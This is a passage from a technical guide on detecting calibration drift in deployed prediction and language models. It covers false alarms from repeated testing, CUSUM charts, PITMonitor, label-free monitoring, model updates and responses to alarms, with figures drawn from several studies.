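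Running totals kept since deployment are slow to show drift. If a system has been calibrated for 10,000 graded answers and then becomes overconfident by 10 points, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy is only 0.9 points after another 1,000 answers. Ebrahim recommends restarting the totals every month or quarter.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, on a sample size chosen in advance, but monitoring means running it repeatedly. In Ebrahim's simulation of a calibrated model, testing ten times at the 5% level and acting on the first rejection raised the false-alarm rate to 21%. Testing at the 0.5% level each time lowered it to 3%.

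Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simulated figure is lower because each check reused the earlier data. An operator who tests only new data each month runs independent tests, and has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The false-positive rate rises with the number of checks. In a simulated comparison of two groups of pupils, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found a rate of 37.6% after 100 checks. The rate also depends on how the checks are spaced, so no single correction factor works for every schedule.

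Splitting the data by type of query has a similar effect. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) computed ordinary 95% intervals for 40 patient profiles. At least one interval missed the true value in 18.9% of simulations with a single check, and in 76.2% with 20 checks.

If the operator knows the number of checks in advance, dividing the 5% false-alarm limit among them is simple and works well. For monitoring with no planned end, anytime-valid tests keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. In a simulation of six equally good models in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), ordinary tests produced errors in 30% to 51% of runs over 200 checks, compared with 1.6% for an anytime-valid test.

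Anytime-valid tests are less likely to detect a real difference at any given sample size than an ordinary test planned for that size. With 200 pupils per group, the anytime-valid tests in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* detected a real effect in 17% to 21% of simulations, compared with 52% for the ordinary test.

### The calibration CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of evidence that a process has changed. Factories have used such charts since the 1950s. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to calibration in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*. Their version needs only scores and outcomes, so it also works for a model that the operator can access only through a provider's interface.

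The operator first chooses a kind of miscalibration to look for. If p is the stated confidence, the chart compares it with an alternative probability

g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Here δ multiplies the odds of being right and γ is the slope, so this is the level-and-slope model above, with α = ln δ and β = γ. To look for overconfidence at every score, the operator could set δ to 0.5 and γ to 1, which changes a confidence of 0.90 to 0.82.

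Each graded answer adds the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is under g than under p:

- a right answer with a confidence of 0.90 adds ln(0.818 / 0.90) = −0.095
- a wrong answer with the same confidence adds ln(0.182 / 0.10) = +0.598

If the total falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero so that a long good period can't hide a later problem. At this score, the total tends to fall while accuracy is 90% and rise once accuracy drops below about 86%.

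To set the alarm limit at each step, the operator simulates thousands of outcomes using the stated confidence as the true probability, calculates the resulting totals, and chooses a limit that only a small share of them exceed. If that share is 0.5%, a calibrated system should have a false alarm about once every 200 steps.

In simulations by Franck and colleagues with one graded outcome per step, false alarms came every 225 to 234 outcomes on average. When the odds or the slope had doubled or halved, the alarm came after 28 to 43 outcomes. Grading three outcomes per step cut the delay to between 16 and 20 steps but required 49 to 59 outcomes, so larger batches detect a change sooner but need more labels.

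They also tried the chart on a network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They left all birds and aeroplanes out of the training and recalibration data. The chart raised no alarm over the first 3,500 images monitored, which also had no birds or aeroplanes. After that, half the images showed one or the other, and the chart raised an alarm 32 images after this change. It would probably have taken longer if only a few of the new images had shown unfamiliar things.

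The chart's main weakness is that the operator has to choose the right alternative. Two of the four charts that Franck and colleagues ran on these images missed the change. Their simulations always used the alternative that matched the true change, so the delays of 28 to 43 outcomes are probably optimistic. The chart also assumes independent outcomes and a system that was well calibrated at the start. It limits how often false alarms occur, but one will eventually occur.

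### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduced PITMonitor, an anytime-valid monitor that tests for any lasting change in how outcomes relate to forecasts. The operator therefore doesn't have to specify a kind of miscalibration.

Its name comes from the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the position of an outcome within the forecast. If a model gave a 30% chance to values below the one that occurred, the PIT is 0.3. For a calibrated model, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The method then works as follows:

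1. Rank each new PIT among all those so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. Before seeing the next rank, bet on where it will fall, using a histogram of past ranks. If there are 100 bins and the histogram puts 2% of its weight on the bin where the rank lands, the bet pays 0.02 × 100 = 2 times the stake.
3. Update the winnings. At step t, add a new stake of 1 / (t(t + 1)) to the previous winnings and multiply the sum by the payoff.
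4. Raise an alarm when the winnings reach 20.

The method places a new stake at every step so that it can detect changes that begin late, and the stakes add up to 1 over all time. If nothing has changed, each bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever turning the total stake of 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 numerical forecasts before a change and 2,500 after it. Its false-alarm rate was 3.8%, and it detected the change in all the other streams. The delay depended on the kind of change:

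| Change | PITMonitor's mean delay | ADWIN's mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three stages | 1,919 | 115 |

An operator who grades 50 answers a week would wait about 11 days for 77 labels and nearly nine months for 1,919. ADWIN, an older general-purpose drift detector, did better on this benchmark. It was faster in every case and had a false-alarm rate of only 0.9% over a window of 2,500 forecasts, though it has no guarantee over an unlimited period.

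PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, but never when a model has been equally overconfident from the start. Detection slows after a long stable period, because the ranks then depend on a large body of old data. For answers marked right or wrong, a case Farran did not test, the PIT needs added randomness. If the model's confidence is 0.8, an operator could draw a random value between 0 and 0.2 for a wrong answer and between 0.2 and 1 for a right one.

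### When the guarantee fails

The anytime guarantee holds only if the PITs are independent and come from the same distribution before any change. Real traffic may violate these assumptions, since a news event can bring a thousand similar questions in an afternoon.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a related monitor, also based on ranks and bets, on five real series, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. At the 5% level, at most about 7 of 135 runs should have raised a false alarm, but all 135 raised an alarm. On artificial data that met the assumptions, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the cause was the data it received. The real series may have contained some drift, but the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial series without drift, because the forecasting system kept adjusting itself.

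Each alarm made the system adapt faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, the faster adaptation made the forecasting error 12 times as large as without the monitor. Anyone who plans to recalibrate automatically after an alarm should first run the monitor on a period with no known problems and count the alarms.

Late labels also break the guarantee because simple anytime-valid tests of calibration multiply the evidence from successive forecasts, which requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes two repairs for longer delays. One changes the rule for raising an alarm, and the other redefines the evidence from each forecast, which severely reduces the test's power.

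Anytime-valid tests make it easy to combine evidence from different types of query. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an operator can average the evidence without further correction, even if the types are related. But if only one of 40 types has drifted and the others contribute almost nothing, its evidence must reach 800 before the average reaches 20.

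### Monitoring without labels

When labels are scarce, Klaise and colleagues suggest tracking the model's inputs and outputs as a proxy for its performance. An operator can compare this week's queries or confidence scores with an earlier sample and test whether they come from the same distribution. This is quick and needs no labels, but it can't show whether a change has hurt performance, because the new queries may be just as easy as the old ones. It can also miss a drop in performance, because when a fact changes, the model's answers may become wrong while the queries and scores look the same.

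It is tempting to estimate accuracy from confidence. In a calibrated system, mean confidence equals accuracy, so a fall in mean confidence from 0.90 to 0.84 would suggest that accuracy has fallen by 6 points. The error in this estimate is

mean confidence − true accuracy,

which is the signed gap with its sign reversed. The estimate is right only when the signed gap is zero, and whether it is zero is what the operator wants to find out. If the operator fills in the missing labels in every bin this way, accuracy matches confidence by construction and ECE is zero for any system at all. In the earlier example with a growing share of unfamiliar queries, the estimate would have stayed at 90% while accuracy fell to 76%.

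Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, avoid this circularity by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error so that at most about 20% of flagged cases are false flags. In production, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when it rises by more than chance would explain. Their false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags are no more common in production than in the labelled data, which nobody can check without labels.

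The second model only has to be accurate enough to tell large errors from small ones. On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, only about 2% of its alarms were false, but it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

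*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) extends the idea to classifiers that screen text for safety. It sets its alarm thresholds by simulating thousands of streams from the first 2,000 items, so any fault already present in those items counts as normal.

These methods track changes in accuracy, so they may raise an alarm when a system's confidence and accuracy fall together, even if calibration is intact. They are probably most useful for choosing which queries to grade. An operator can grade more of the queries that an error predictor flags and use the weights described above to keep the overall estimate unbiased.

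### Model updates

Updates are the easiest cause of drift to prepare for. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends keeping an audit set, a fixed collection of items with known answers, and rerunning it whenever the provider, version, precision or settings change. If reliability falls materially, the operator should pause or return to the old version. The audit set can't reveal a change in what users ask, so the random sample of live queries is still needed.

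Old calibration data do not carry over to a new model. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters with one that had 0.5 billion, aiming to keep the rate of missed answers below 10%. The rate was 9.9% when the new model was calibrated on fresh data and 16.4% when the old model's scores were reused.

Fine-tuning a model can also greatly change how well a confidence score ranks its answers by quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this for various scores, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on a reading test, the result for average token probability rose from 0.06 to 0.35, while the result for another score fell from 0.09 to −0.24. An operator who chose a score before fine-tuning should compare the scores again afterwards.

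### Responding to an alarm

The operator should check the labels before changing the model. If the alarm seems real, the operator should raise the abstention threshold or send more answers to people while looking for the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that old calibration guarantees may no longer hold after such a break. Those guarantees would include the error limit behind a conformal threshold.

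No single number identifies the cause, but some combinations point to one.

| What changed | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, with the same accuracy at each score | A different mix of easy and hard queries | Check that staff can handle the declined queries |
| Signed gap in most types of query, with a steady slope | A general change in difficulty, or a model update | Recalibrate and reset the threshold |
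| Slope and AUROC both fell | New kinds of query, or a score that no longer suits the model | Look for the affected group, then retrain or change the score |
| Signed gap in one type of query | A new topic or outdated facts | Decline or review that type, and update the model's sources |
| Results on the audit set, right after an update | The new model or prompt | Go back to the old version, or recalibrate |
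| The grader's results on answers that people have graded | The grader | Correct the grader and regrade |

Selective risk can rise in any of these cases except the first and the last, and it may rise in the first if more of the answered queries have scores close to the threshold. It is therefore a better guide to how urgent the problem is than to its cause.

Franck and colleagues advise against only recalibrating after an alarm. If a new kind of query caused the alarm, a recalibration map fitted to the current mix of queries would fail again when the mix changed.

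When the source of the inputs has changed permanently, it is usually worth collecting labels to fit a new recalibration map. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports tests on ordinary text converted to capital letters. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and its ECE, averaged over several datasets, rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A map fitted on the original text lowered the ECE to 0.169, and a map fitted on the capitalized text lowered it to 0.116. The old map thus gave 63% of the improvement that the new one did, but only about 38% for a fine-tuned version of the model. Neither map can restore the lost accuracy, which requires retraining the model or, in this case, converting the text back.

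### Evidence from deployed systems

The most detailed evidence comes from fields that were predicting risks long before language models existed. Xu replayed past mortgage records month by month, using only the information available at the time, and followed two models from January 2016, one retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. The monitor for the level raised its first alarm in January 2018 for both models, so yearly retraining did not prevent a change in level. The main test for a low slope raised no alarm for either model, but a more sensitive rule detected a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018. In this case, correcting the level would have been the right first response, and the frozen model would have needed a closer look a few months later.

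Franck and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Davis and colleagues for detecting calibration drift in clinical prediction models. The method updates a logistic regression as new patients arrive and monitors its coefficients for changes. It works only for logistic regression, which is one reason Franck and colleagues built a chart that needs just scores and outcomes.

Ebrahim examined records of about 70,000 patients with diabetes at 130 US hospitals. A model fitted on half of them predicted who in the other half would return to hospital within 30 days. The slope was 0.85. In the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the model predicted that 16.9% would return, and 15.2% did. The tests clearly detected the miscalibration, yet predictions were off by less than one percentage point for nine patients in ten. With this much data, an operator needs to decide in advance how large a gap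 matters, or harmless gaps will cause constant alarms. (The two halves were a random split, so this is evidence of miscalibration and says nothing about drift.)

There is little public evidence on the calibration of deployed language models. None of the studies above follows a model's calibration on live queries over months, and benchmark results can't show how quickly real users change what they ask. A review of how deployed AI systems are monitored by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), drew on three workshops and a literature survey, and reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibration metrics should become a standard part of benchmark reports. That would give operators a starting point for each new model, but they would still need their own graded samples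 to learn how fast its calibration drifts and how often to check it.
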